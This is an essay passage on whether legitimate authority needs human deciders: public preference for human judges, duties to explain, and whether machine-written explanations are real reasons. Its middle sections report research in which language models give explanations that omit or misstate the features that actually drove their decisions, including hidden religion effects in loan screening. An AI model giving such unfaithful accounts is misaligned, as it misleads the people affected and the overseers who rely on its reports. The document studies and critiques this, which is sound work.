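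People seem able to separate the two questions. When Bansak and Paulson's respondents chose between a human and an algorithm, they gave almost the same weight to the errors of each. The double standard is real, but it doesn't explain the preference in that experiment.

### When the preference remains

People who want a human involved mainly to catch mistakes should want this more strongly when mistakes are common. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested this on 1,919 US job seekers, who each made eight choices between pairs of hiring systems. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, whether applicants could appeal to a human, and what share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%).

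Giving a human the final decision raised a system's chance of being chosen by about 27 percentage points, roughly as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. The human added 28.5 points when the error rate was 10%, 28.9 when it was 20% and 23.9 when it was 30%. The right to appeal added 15.6 points on average, and its effect did not grow with the error rate either. Applicants may have doubted that appeals work in a system that makes many mistakes, and their hypothetical choices had no consequences for them. Still, the result is hard to explain if people value a human only as a check on errors.

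Wang and colleagues point out that concern for standing or dignity would produce this pattern. Prejudice would too, because someone who dislikes machines will dislike them at every error rate. Experiments of this kind can't separate the two. Researchers can rule out explanations based on accuracy, hearings and reasons by holding them fixed, but that still leaves a preference for humans as such. Whether that preference is reasonable depends on whether a human decision provides anything worth having.

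Suppose a friend forgets your wedding, and an automated service sends you a beautifully worded apology on his behalf. You would rather have a clumsy one from him, and improving the service's wording wouldn't change that. This preference isn't a prejudice, because we can say what his own apology would give you, which is his admission that he let you down.

Suppose white litigants in some town rate white judges half a point fairer than Black judges who have the same record, hold the same hearings and give the same reasons. This gap is about as large as the one between human and AI judges, and it might be just as stable. The court would still have no reason to assign white judges to white litigants. A judge's race gives the decision no quality that a litigant could claim a right to, and by giving in to the preference, the court would treat the Black judges as inferiors.

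The preference for human deciders is only partly comparable to a racial preference. A court that chooses a human over a program doesn't insult the program, unless it has moral status, so the preference is less objectionable than the racial one. But a preference doesn't deserve weight just because it insults no one. If litigants wanted judges born on a Sunday, that would insult hardly anyone, and a court still shouldn't jail more harmless people to please them. The preference for humans needs a justification, as the preference for a friend's own apology has, and surveys can't supply one.

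Some preferences that mention race are really preferences for equal treatment. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that at least some judges treat people of different races differently. A Black defendant who asks for a Black judge for this reason wants something that a fair judge of any race could provide. Similarly, many people who ask for a human may want someone to read the file properly, and a machine that does so meets their concern.

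### Giving weight to a mistaken preference

Even if the preference for human deciders is entirely mistaken, officials might have a reason to respect it, since people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair. Imagine that a machine decides 95% of cases correctly but people comply with only 80% of its rulings, while a human court decides 90% correctly and people comply with 90% of its rulings. If compliance doesn't depend on whether a ruling is correct, people obey a correct ruling in 76% of the machine's cases (0.95 × 0.80) and 81% of the human court's (0.90 × 0.90), so the human court does more good despite being less accurate.

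The experiments don't show that compliance would fall this far, since they measure opinions and hypothetical choices. People also go along with procedures they doubt. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 7.8% of job seekers rated AI hiring as illegitimate and still intended to apply to employers that use it.

If compliance were the only reason to respect the preference for human deciders, an empty review that reassured everyone would be as good as a real one. People can be reassured by very little. Henning and Langenbach found that fairness ratings rose when a letter included the uninformative statement that the decision followed the applicable regulations. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 7,651 participants and found that having a human review an algorithm's recommendation eliminated the gap, even when the review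 was minimal. The review closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. They warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

People's greater willingness to obey the deciders they prefer can't give that preference moral authority either. If white litigants in the imagined town were more likely to defy Black judges, the court would have a reason to enforce its rulings more firmly, and perhaps to explain them better, but not to replace the judges.

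Another argument is that people are entitled to choose how they are governed, even if they choose badly. A country may keep trial by jury even if professional judges would make fewer mistakes. In a 2020 referendum, according to Bansak and Paulson, Californians rejected a plan to replace cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments, after a campaign costing roughly $10 million that portrayed the algorithms as discriminatory. Even if the campaign misled voters into the wrong choice, their right to choose gave the state a reason to abide by the result.

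A survey doesn't create the same reason, because its respondents aren't deciding anything. The averages in these experiments may not even show what most people want. Wang and colleagues note that such an average combines how many people prefer an option with how strongly they prefer it, so it can favour humans even when the majority would choose the machine. Even a real vote wouldn't entitle a majority to bar Black judges, and it is at least doubtful that it would entitle them to choose a bail system that jails 400 more harmless people a year when most of the voters will never come before a bail court.

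Within those limits, the entitlement supports whatever the public chooses. If Californians had voted for the algorithms, the same reasoning would have required the state to use them. The entitlement gives a public the right to insist on human deciders, but it doesn't make them a condition of legitimate authority where the public has chosen otherwise.

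## Why those who exercise power owe reasons

Besides accuracy, a human decision-maker might provide an explanation. Before asking whether a machine could provide one too, we need to know why people who exercise power have to explain themselves. Nobody has to explain turning down a dinner invitation, but a benefits office that refuses a claim without saying why seems to do something wrong, even if the refusal is correct. Philosophers disagree about whether the office wrongs the claimant, the public or both.

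### The publicity requirement

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that it mainly wrongs the public. The argument concerns governing, which means settling, implementing and enforcing the norms of an institution. It runs as follows:

1. Where the stakes are high, people who govern must do so in the right way and must have the right to do so. Good results aren't enough.
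2. They meet these standards only if the people who authorise them can find out that they do.
3. The public can find this out only if those who govern can explain how they reached their decisions and who made them.
4. So those who govern must be able to explain their decisions to the political community.

Lazar argues that anyone with power over others threatens their freedom, their equality and their control over their shared life. Strict rules and democratic authorisation reduce this threat, but using the power wisely doesn't, so even the subjects of a wise and kindly dictator have a good reason to overthrow him. This is Lazar's reply to those who reject the first step because they think the right to rule comes from competence alone.

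The second step is Lazar's publicity requirement. A reasonably competent citizen must be able to tell whether those in power are governing legitimately, though she needn't follow every technical detail. Limits on power are of little use if nobody can tell when an official breaks them. Lazar's bolder claim, that people who can't tell whether they are being treated as equals are not being treated as equals, seems too strong. Suppose a company pays men and women equally but keeps all salaries secret. The women could fairly complain that they must take their employer's word for this, but they aren't paid less than the men. The argument depends only on the weaker point about limits on power.

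Lazar also argues that authority can't be given in secret. Suppose a town wants 100 special constables to fine people for littering. A computer picks them at random, notifies each one privately and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up a wrapper that you didn't drop. The computer did select her, but she can't prove it. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her authority. A public register of names would solve this problem, but a registered constable could still pick on people for no reason. The example shows that people must be able to check who holds power, but not that those who hold it must explain each use.

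Another argument comes closer to showing that officials owe the public reasons. Officials act in the public's name, so the public shares responsibility for what they do and needs some access to their reasons. Lazar gives the example of a person who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well. She is less in charge of her life than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. A community that governs itself by a process it can't follow is in a similar position. Lazar accepts that nobody fully understands their own decisions, so opacity reduces a community's self-government without ending it.

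Those in power can't meet the requirement just by showing that their decisions were permissible. The magistrate with the forged commission could hire a clerk to write a sound legal argument for every verdict he sold. The townspeople would then have an excellent justification for each verdict, but they still wouldn't know about the bribes or the forgery.

The political theorists Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari apply a similar requirement to officials and judges, who carry out laws they didn't make. According to *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), they hold that democratic legitimacy requires that the public can understand and evaluate the reasoning behind decisions. An official's authority comes from the legislature, so people need reasons that connect her decision both to the law and to the facts of the case. Suppose parliament grants housing to families in urgent need,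 and a program ranks applicants by how much they resemble past recipients. The ranking may usually pick out families in urgent need, but it gives a family no way to tell whether their own place in it reflects their need.

### What the person affected needs

In Kafka's novel *The Trial*, officers arrest Josef K. without telling him the charge. A year later the state executes him, and he still doesn't know what he was accused of or how the process worked. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) uses his story to argue that each person has an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to have a say in the rules, plan around them, and challenge mistakes and unfairness. People need explanations to do these things, so Vredenburgh thinks they have a right to them from any institution that has power over them and that they can't realistically avoid. This right applies even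 when an institution is staffed entirely by humans, as K.'s court was.

To plan, a loan applicant needs to know what the lender's rules reward and how people in her position can satisfy them. To challenge a refusal, she needs to know which rule the lender applied and why anyone thought it appropriate. Vredenburgh illustrates this with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected for all of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no such help, and could have the same evidence without realising that anything was wrong, because nobody had told them what the test was meant to measure or why it mattered for the job.

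Vredenburgh thinks a general description of the rules is usually enough to satisfy this right, which also keeps the burden on institutions tolerable. The right doesn't require access to anyone's private thoughts. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, checked for overpaid benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. A fruit picker might earn $26,000 in six months and correctly claim benefits for the other six, when she earns nothing. The program would count $1,000 of income in each of the year's 26 fortnights and send her a debt notice. Once she knows the rule, she can see the mistake without knowing how the software works.

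In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge base a similar right on consent. Someone who applies for a credit card agrees to let the company process her data, but a system that keeps learning may use it in ways nobody could have described to her beforehand. Her consent is therefore incomplete. Kim and Routledge argue that the company can help complete it by committing to give her explanations later, both when its system harms her and when she wants to know how it is using her data. In 2019, for example, the Apple Card gave David Hansson a credit limit twenty times his wife Jamie's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. A representative blamed the algorithm. On this view, Jamie was entitled to know which features of her data had produced her limit.

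This argument works better for businesses than for governments, because courts and tax offices don't ask for consent. Kim and Routledge acknowledge that the right loses much of its basis where consent isn't needed.

Other philosophers doubt that the right exists. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases it is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what its supporters want. Sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they think such cases are too rare to support a right. Elanor Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes instead. An audit might well have helped Behm more than a letter would, since a regulator can compare thousands of applicants and he couldn't. But an auditor has to know what the test was for before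 she can tell whether it failed, and whether the fruit picker's debt notice was a bad outcome depends on the benefit rules. Audits can reduce the number of people who need an explanation, but they can't replace explanations altogether.

### Plato's two doctors

The arguments from planning and contesting treat reasons as useful to the people who receive them. Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, argues that giving reasons is also a form of respect. The rule of law requires, among other things, that officials apply the laws they have announced. Tasioulas thinks the main point of this is to respect people's rational autonomy, their capacity to step back from their inclinations, weigh the reasons for and against an action, and act on their conclusion. People who know the law can take it into account when they decide what to do. A judge who explains how the law applies to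 them treats them as people who can follow an argument.

Tasioulas illustrates this with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. The slaves' doctor hurries from patient to patient, prescribing what trial and error has taught him. He neither explains their illness nor listens to them, and he gives his orders "with all the arrogance of a tyrant". The doctor of free citizens investigates the disease, learns from the patient and teaches him, and prescribes nothing until he has persuaded the patient. Plato used the comparison to argue that laws should have preambles explaining their purpose. Tasioulas extends the argument to judges, whose reasons help the losing side understand the ruling, check it against the law, and see that the court considered their arguments.

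The comparison is imperfect because a patient can refuse treatment, while a litigant has to obey the ruling whether or not it persuades her. That arguably makes reasons more important in court, because they are the only part of the process that still appeals to her judgement. A more serious difficulty is that the slaves' doctor might cure more people. Tasioulas accepts that gains in consistency or efficiency could sometimes outweigh respect for rational autonomy.

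### Who can demand reasons

Lazar thinks explanations are owed mainly to the public, while Vredenburgh thinks they are owed to the people affected. Appeal courts need them too. These three audiences want different things. For example, if the check on Catherine Taylor's housing application matched her to a stranger's criminal record, each would want a different explanation.

Taylor needs to know which fact counted against her. If the letter gives "criminal record" as the reason, she can reply that she doesn't have one, but she can't if it mentions only a failed background check. According to Vredenburgh, English law makes officials give reasons partly to meet this need, because people must be able to tell whether they can appeal.

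An appeal court needs more detail. It has to see the evidence, the rule and how the office applied the rule to the evidence, because it may find a legal error that Taylor would never notice. For instance, she might have a record after all, but for an offence that the housing rules don't cover.

The public has more interest in the system that produced Taylor's file than in the file itself. Citizens need to know how often the check makes false matches, who decided to rely on it, and why anyone thought a criminal record should count. Lazar accepts that explanations of whole systems can satisfy the publicity requirement, and that officials need only be able to explain their decisions if asked. *Beyond transparency* (2025) adds that the public needs justifications that it can understand and that appeal to politically determined standards. Publishing the code would leave people dependent on experts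 to interpret it. Telling Taylor that she would have passed without the record would not help the public decide whether the rule was good.

A good explanation for one audience can therefore be useless to another. No one reading a clear letter to Taylor would learn that the same software had rejected a thousand other people by mistake, and she couldn't tell from a published error rate that her own rejection was one of the mistakes.

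### Juries and other silent deciders

A jury in an English or American criminal trial announces whether the defendant is guilty and doesn't say why. Similarly, Huq notes that the US Supreme Court turns away most cases without comment. If authority depended on giving reasons for every decision, juries would have no authority.

The Supreme Court is the easier case, because when it declines to hear an appeal it usually leaves in place a ruling that another court has already explained. No other body explains a jury's verdict. But much of the process is public, including how the court chose the jurors, what evidence they heard and what the judge told them about the law, and an appeal court can review the judge's instructions. This may be enough to satisfy Lazar's version of the duty, since the public can examine the system even though it can't examine the verdict.

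If that is enough for a jury, it might also be enough for a machine. A court could publish how it chose a program, what evidence the program received and what question it had to answer, then let the program announce a verdict without reasons. Auditors could test the program more thoroughly than they could test a jury, by running it on thousands of invented cases and changing one detail at a time.

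People who find this much worse than a jury may care that jurors are fellow citizens. Tasioulas describes the jury as a way for ordinary citizens to take part in judging one another. That may be a good reason to keep juries, but it has nothing to do with explanations, since jurors don't give any. Anyone who uses it to defend requiring a human decision-maker needs to argue separately for the value of being judged by fellow citizens.

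### When accuracy might excuse opacity

Most patients would prefer a treatment that works better for unknown reasons to one that doctors can explain. Lazar argues that citizens are in a different position because medicine has special features. Trials can show that the treatment works, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. Often none of these conditions holds when governments exercise power. In bail cases, Lazar adds, randomised trials are impossible because nobody can find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

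This last claim goes too far. The New York bail study partly solved this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges. Where researchers can measure accuracy this way, the medical comparison is persuasive. If an opaque program would keep 400 harmless people a year out of jail, it is hard to tell them that they must go to jail so that everyone else can follow the reasoning.

But accuracy can excuse unexplained decisions only if we can measure that accuracy without looking at the reasons. No follow-up study can show whether a court interpreted an unclear contract correctly, or whether a family's need was urgent enough under the statute. The only way to check such a decision is to examine the reasons for it, so a government that says its unexplained decisions are more accurate is asking people to take this on trust.

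An institution can also explain a lot about a system without explaining its inner workings, which makes the choice less stark. It can say what rule the system is supposed to apply, what data the system uses, how often it errs and who approved it. Lazar uses this point to answer the objection that humans are opaque too because they often invent their reasons after the fact. A human institution can show what procedure it followed and what evidence it used without knowing what an official was thinking.

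That answer protects machines as much as human officials, and Lazar accepts that algorithms could in principle meet the same demands. The duty falls on whoever governs, so a ministry that uses a program must be able to explain the program's decisions. Tasioulas would add that someone must also be answerable for each ruling, and that a machine's written reasons might not reflect the real grounds of its decision. But the duty to explain doesn't require that a human decided the case, and humans can also fail to meet it, as did one of Plato's doctors and the officials who never told Josef K. what he had done.

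## Whether an explanation written by a machine counts as giving reasons

Suppose a program refuses Nadia's application for a student visa. The law permits a refusal when an applicant hasn't shown that she will leave at the end of her course. The refusal letter cites this rule and the fact that she has no job waiting at home and owns no property there. The letter is clear, and an immigration lawyer would find no mistake in it. But the program actually refused her because of the town she comes from. If she had come from the next town, it would have approved an otherwise identical application, and the letter would have cited her parents and her return ticket instead.

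The ministry that uses the program owes Nadia reasons, and she has a page of them. Whether that page fulfills the ministry's duty depends on how an explanation must be connected to the decision it explains.

### Tasioulas's four worries

Tasioulas raises four worries about machine explanations, with complex statistical systems in mind. There may be no explanation to give, because the owner keeps the system's workings secret or because even its makers can't trace them. If there is an explanation, it may be too technical for ordinary citizens to follow.

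An explanation that people can follow may also be of the wrong kind. One system that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies relied on whether there was snow in the picture. That explains its answers without justifying them. Lex Machina, a program that apparently predicts the outcome of US patent cases better than patent lawyers do, uses facts such as the names of the judges and law firms and the value of the claim. If a court let it decide cases, a losing inventor might get a clear explanation that had nothing to do with patent law, for instance that his law firm rarely wins before this judge.

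The last of Tasioulas's four worries is that a machine might produce a proper legal justification that played no part in the decision, which he compares to fool's gold. Only this worry applies to Nadia's letter, since she has an explanation, can understand it, and can see that it cites the right rule. Language models have made letters like hers easy to produce, so much of the argument now depends on this worry.

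Some systems are easy to classify. A ministry could have one program score the applicants and another write the letters without any information about how the score was reached. We can tell from the design alone that those letters are not genuine explanations. If a program refuses everyone whose savings fall below a published limit, "your savings were below the limit" is the true explanation. Tasioulas allows that fixed-rule systems like this one might overcome his worries about explanation. A language model that works through the file in writing and then decides is harder to classify.

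### Operative and supporting reasons

A decision's operative reasons are the considerations that produced it. Its supporting reasons would justify it, whether or not they produced it. In Nadia's case, her home town is the operative reason for the refusal, and her lack of a job and her lack of property are supporting reasons. Volokh asks machine judges only for supporting reasons, and he chose his words carefully to avoid promising more.

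Cox calls an explanation aligned when the reasons it offers in support of a decision are also the ones that produced the decision. Nadia's explanation isn't aligned, and this harms her in several ways. She might spend a year finding an employer who promises her a job, apply again and get another refusal. Other applicants with no job or property receive visas because they come from elsewhere. She also can't object to the use of her home town, which may well be illegal, because she doesn't know it was used. She might have been better off with no explanation, since a bare verdict like a jury's at least doesn't send anyone after the wrong remedy.

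An officer with a grudge against her town could have written the same letter and done her the same harm. Misalignment is therefore a reason to prefer human deciders only if machines' explanations are misaligned more often than people's.

### The syntax monster

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that machines' explanations are always misaligned, however good the technology becomes:

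1. In any desirable legal system, a valid judgment must rest on a rationale of a kind that could justify it, such as a rule or a precedent.
2. The output of an AI system rests on correlations, such as patterns in past legal texts.
3. A correlation is not the kind of thing that could justify a judgment.
4. So an AI system can't make valid judgments, even if they match a good judge's word for word.

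Ebrahimi Afrouzi illustrates this with a "syntax monster" that studies which patterns of characters tend to follow which, and uses them to predict exactly what any human judge would write. Suppose it rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks for the basis of the ruling, the true answer is that certain strings of letters usually come after certain others. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably laugh and walk away. The monster could replace an economist who forecasts the market, because the economist relies on correlations too. But it couldn't replace even a dull judge who applies rules mechanically, because a judge who says "There is a rule that we should" is at least trying to justify the ruling, though perhaps poorly.

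If the argument works, Nadia's letter would be worthless because correlations produced it, even if her home town had played no part.

The second premise describes older systems better than current ones. Ebrahimi Afrouzi holds that when we say an AI system decides something, we really mean that it predicts what people would regard as right. The main example is a content moderation system that flags the posts a human moderator would probably flag. This is a fair description of a system trained only to imitate people. But developers also train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct answer whether or not a person would have given it. These models write out intermediate steps, and those steps become part of the input for the answer. If a model's steps include the rule about leaving at the end of the course, and altering that rule changes the model's decision, then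 the rule helped to produce the decision, much as it does when a dull judge applies it.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi could reply that only correlations underlie the machine's explanation. But only the activity of neurons underlies a judge's reasoning, and that doesn't justify anything either. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's answer is that human reasoning emerges from brain activity and isn't reducible to it, whereas an algorithm is reducible to what happens in its circuits. The whole argument depends on this claim, yet Ebrahimi Afrouzi supports it by appealing to a widespread consensus, which is weak evidence. Ebrahimi Afrouzi also grants that machines might understand the law, or even be conscious. It is hard to see why a conscious machine that understood and applied a rule would have no rationale for its decision.

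The argument therefore doesn't rule out that a model's stated reasons could be its operative ones. Whether they are is an empirical question.

### Experiments on models

Researchers call a model's written reasoning (its "chain of thought") faithful when it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes one test, in which researchers cut the reasoning short, paraphrase it or insert mistakes into it. If none of these changes affects the answer, the reasoning probably wasn't producing it.

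Another method is to include a hint about the answer in the question. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied robot courts), in which reasoning models mentioned their reliance on such hints less than 20% of the time. Models often invent a derivation that leads to the hinted answer, according to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of this research. They also sometimes make a mistake in the written steps and then correct it in the answer without mentioning the correction.

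Other results are more favourable. *Lie to Me* reports an earlier test that found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though the test used only one kind of hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, but can become "performative" when the model has already settled on an answer and goes on writing. A model usually needs to write out a long calculation to solve it, but it could easily settle on refusing Nadia before writing anything, in which case its explanation to her could be performative.

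*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to her case. The researchers had seven models screen job candidates, loan applicants and university applicants. They made two versions of each application that differed in one feature, such as the applicant's sex or the formality of the writing, and checked whether the decision changed. They counted a feature as a hidden influence if it shifted decisions by a statistically significant amount and the model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

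Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when explaining the rejection and a minor one when explaining the approval, and mentioned religion in neither explanation. Over 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where changing the applicant's religion changed the decision.

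Most of the hidden influences were about this size, so these models decided most applications as they would have without the feature. But the few applicants for whom the feature was decisive usually got an explanation that left it out, and they had no way to tell that it had decided their case. The hidden influences involving sex or race all favoured women and minorities.

The models also mentioned many influences openly, though some did so much more often than others. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one feature related to race in 67.5% of its responses, and GPT-4.1 in 6%. The test is lenient, though, because it counted a feature as cited even when the response dismissed it as irrelevant, so a letter assuring Nadia that her home town was not a factor would have passed.

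All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But training a model to reason is not enough by itself. On the loan task, Arcuschin and colleagues found the same number of hidden influences in a reasoning model as in a counterpart without that training. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), an older experiment on immigration decisions, found a similar gap. The models stated that an applicant's gender should not matter, but their choices slightly favoured women, as human decisions did.

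### Experiments on people

In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson popularised the suspicion that people invent their reasons after the fact. Two recent experiments test people and models in similar ways, which allows a rough comparison.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked participants to make 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch. The options varied in nine attributes, such as a home's size and kitchen quality. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Participants also described their own choices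 more accurately than observers who had seen every choice, so they weren't just inferring their reasons from what they had done. About half of those choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations stayed high when the researchers excluded these participants.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and a smaller version of it random preferences by training them on the choices of 100 imaginary people, including Macbeth shopping for a condo. The models saw only the choices, not the preferences. When the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed factors such as ceiling height, their reports correlated with the actual weights at 0.54 and 0.50. Versions without the training did little better than chance, so the models weren't relying on general knowledge of what buyers like. After training on examples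 of accurate reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 for preferences that the examples hadn't covered.

The 2024 models described their choices about as accurately as people described their choices of films, but less accurately than people described their choices of homes. With practice, the models became nearly as accurate as people were about homes. The tasks differ too much for a more precise comparison.

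Officials sometimes have a reason to hide what influenced them, while people choosing a film rarely have much of one. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international tribunal. They varied whether a weak precedent favoured the defendant and whether he had certain legally irrelevant personal characteristics. Law professors they surveyed expected the precedent to matter more. It had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the convictions of the two versions of the defendant differed by 45%. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations, but didn't mention the defendant's characteristics. The litigants were therefore in roughly the same position as Nadia, because the reasons they received left out something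 that had affected the decision.

They may not be typical. *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), a larger experiment with 61 federal judges and a car accident case, found no evidence that irrelevant sympathies affected the outcome and only weak evidence that the law did. Law students may differ from judges. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) reports that the law influenced 91 elite students but sympathy didn't, while sympathy influenced 31 judges but the law didn't.

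Human and machine explanations are both often partly accurate, and both can omit the consideration that decided the case. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that only human explanations are true.

### The judge who flips a coin

The judges in these experiments may have been biased, or unaware of what influenced their decisions. Cox argues that even an unbiased judge who knows why she decided as she did will often write an opinion that doesn't match her actual reasons.

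In Cox's simple case, an empty self-driving car is speeding towards a junction where a van full of law students has broken down. Turner, a security researcher, hacks into the car from a coffee shop and makes it swerve. This saves the students, but the car hits a cyclist called Primo, as Turner knew it would. Primo sues, and Turner pleads public necessity, a defence for people who cause harm to protect the public from greater harm.

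Judge Mann finds two theories equally plausible. On one, the defence doesn't protect a defendant who used another person as a mere means of saving others, so Primo should win. On the other, it is a complete defence, so Turner should win. Each theory implies that the answer is obvious and that the opposite ruling would be a serious wrong. Since the judge has no other basis for deciding, it is rational for him to flip a coin. It lands in Turner's favour.

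Mann now has to write his opinion, and he could mention the coin. His options look like this:

| Ruling | If the first theory is right (50%) | If the second theory is right (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Primo wins because the defence doesn't apply | Right | Obviously wrong |
| Turner wins because the defence is complete | Obviously wrong | Right |
| Turner wins, and the opinion explains that the case was hard and a coin settled it | Obviously wrong | Obviously wrong |

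Mann doesn't know which theory is right, but he knows that the last ruling is wrong under both, because both imply that the case isn't a toss-up. To do what a judge ought to do, he must leave the coin out of his opinion and state that public necessity is a complete defence, as if that had settled the matter.

Cox thinks the problem with deciding by coin flip also arises in more ordinary cases. The judge mentioned earlier is 90% confident that the defendant should win, but she rules for the plaintiff because wrongly ruling for the defendant would be much worse. Her opinion would have to defend a theory she thinks is probably false and omit the calculation that led her to it. Cox concludes that the demand for aligned explanations can't be a reason to prefer human judges.

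That is too strong, because Mann's opinion is closer to the truth than Nadia's letter. He flipped the coin only because he thought the theory in his opinion was as likely to be right as its rival, and if he had rejected that theory, Primo would have won. His stated reason therefore contributed to the ruling, though it didn't settle it, whereas Nadia's lack of a job had no effect on the decision about her. The coin also gave both parties the same chance, while Nadia's home town counted against her in the program's decision.

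Cox does show that we can't demand complete alignment between explanation and decision-making from machines while excusing conscientious judges from it. A fair standard for both would require that the stated reasons actually contributed to the decision, and that the explanation not hide any influence the person affected had a right to object to. Mann's opinion arguably meets this standard, unless Primo had a right to object to the coin.

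### Reasons as part of the decision

Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, argues that officials have a duty to think about the cases before them and can't delegate it. On this view, working out the reasons is part of making the decision, so an explanation need not be a report on a decision already made. American law requires agencies to "articulate a satisfactory explanation" for what they do, and Pasquale takes "articulate" to suggest that someone must think as well as supply a rationale.

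Pasquale's main example is a plan in Nevada to have Google's AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents. A human referee would approve or revise each draft, and the state hoped the plan would cut the work from three hours to five minutes. Pasquale contrasts this with *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about land that First Nations women considered sacred. The minister had to consider the representations people had made about the land, but he relied on a summary. The judges held that he had to apply his own mind to what the documents said. Pasquale doesn't expect a minister to read every page of a 700-page file, and he exempts simple, low-stakes matters such as a ticket for a driver filmed running a red light.

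Writing the reasons can plausibly change the decision. Cox describes a judge who feels sure how a case should come out until she tries to write the opinion and finds that it "won't write". She would not have discovered this by reading someone else's finished draft. Katz and Zamir, in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, report a common expectation that writing reasons makes judges deliberate more and follow the law more closely. But writing reasons does not guarantee this, since the judges in the appeal experiment wrote them too.

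But this is an argument for working out the reasons before settling on the outcome, which a machine can also do. A model that goes through Nadia's file before deciding might find that a refusal "won't write" and approve her. A judge who picks the winner and then looks for arguments doesn't get this benefit from writing.

*Tickner* is not a reason to favour humans over machines either. A summary by human assistants was not good enough, because the statute gave the decision to the minister personally. The case does not settle whether a legislature could give such a decision to a program.

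Pasquale also calls generative AI "merely a next-token predictor", a claim with the same weakness as Ebrahimi Afrouzi's second premise. He adds that generative AI lacks the felt experience that helps an official understand how a refusal would affect someone. That may be a good objection, but it concerns empathy, and an official could feel for Nadia and still send her a false explanation.

### What the ministry would have to do

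A prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) instructs models to write only reasoning that reflects how they really reason, and to leave out nothing that is causally important to the answer. Nadia's letter breaks both rules. A letter telling her she had lost because of her home town would follow them, but it wouldn't justify the refusal. The ministry must also show that the law allows the considerations that produced the decision. Still, the honest letter would be more useful to her than the one she got, because she could take it to court.

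The ministry can experiment on the program to check whether a letter is true, since reading the letter isn't enough. Suppose it runs Nadia's file 100 times as it stands and 100 times with a different home town, and the program approves her 10 times in the first set and 60 times in the second. If the letter doesn't mention her home town, it has left out something important. Suppose the ministry then adds a job offer to the original file, and the program still approves her only 10 times in 100. Her lack of a job didn't have the effect that the letter claimed. Nobody can test a human officer this way, because she would remember the file.

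Such tests can detect only the influences that someone thinks to look for. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model propose the features to vary, and they concede that their method misses any feature the model doesn't propose. A program might respond to Nadia's school or postcode instead of her town. So the ministry could never prove that a letter is complete, though it could publish the tests it has run and let applicants ask for others on their own files.

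If the tests show that the stated reasons produced the decision and reveal no improper influence, the ministry has given Nadia reasons in the sense that matters for planning and appeal. It would also have better evidence that those reasons are true than it usually has for an officer's letter. If it only attaches a fluent letter to each refusal, it hasn't given reasons, even when every refusal is legally correct.

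## Standing to blame and punish

When the ministry refuses Nadia a visa, it doesn't accuse her of anything, so it may owe her only a true explanation. But a judge who sends a burglar to prison for 14 months takes away his freedom and also tells him, on the public's behalf, that he did wrong. Even if a program chose the right number of months and gave its real reasons, the burglar might question whether it had the standing to blame him.

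Standing is the entitlement of a particular person or body to blame or punish, as distinct from whether the target deserves it. Say you arrive an hour late for your sister's birthday dinner with no excuse. You deserve a reproach, but it would be out of place from your brother, who missed her last three birthdays, from the cousin who talked you into staying for another drink, or from a stranger at the next table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on blame calls these faults hypocrisy, complicity and meddling. Because all three people lack standing, you could admit the offence and still fairly reply, "Who are you to blame me?" Your sister would still be entitled to reproach you.

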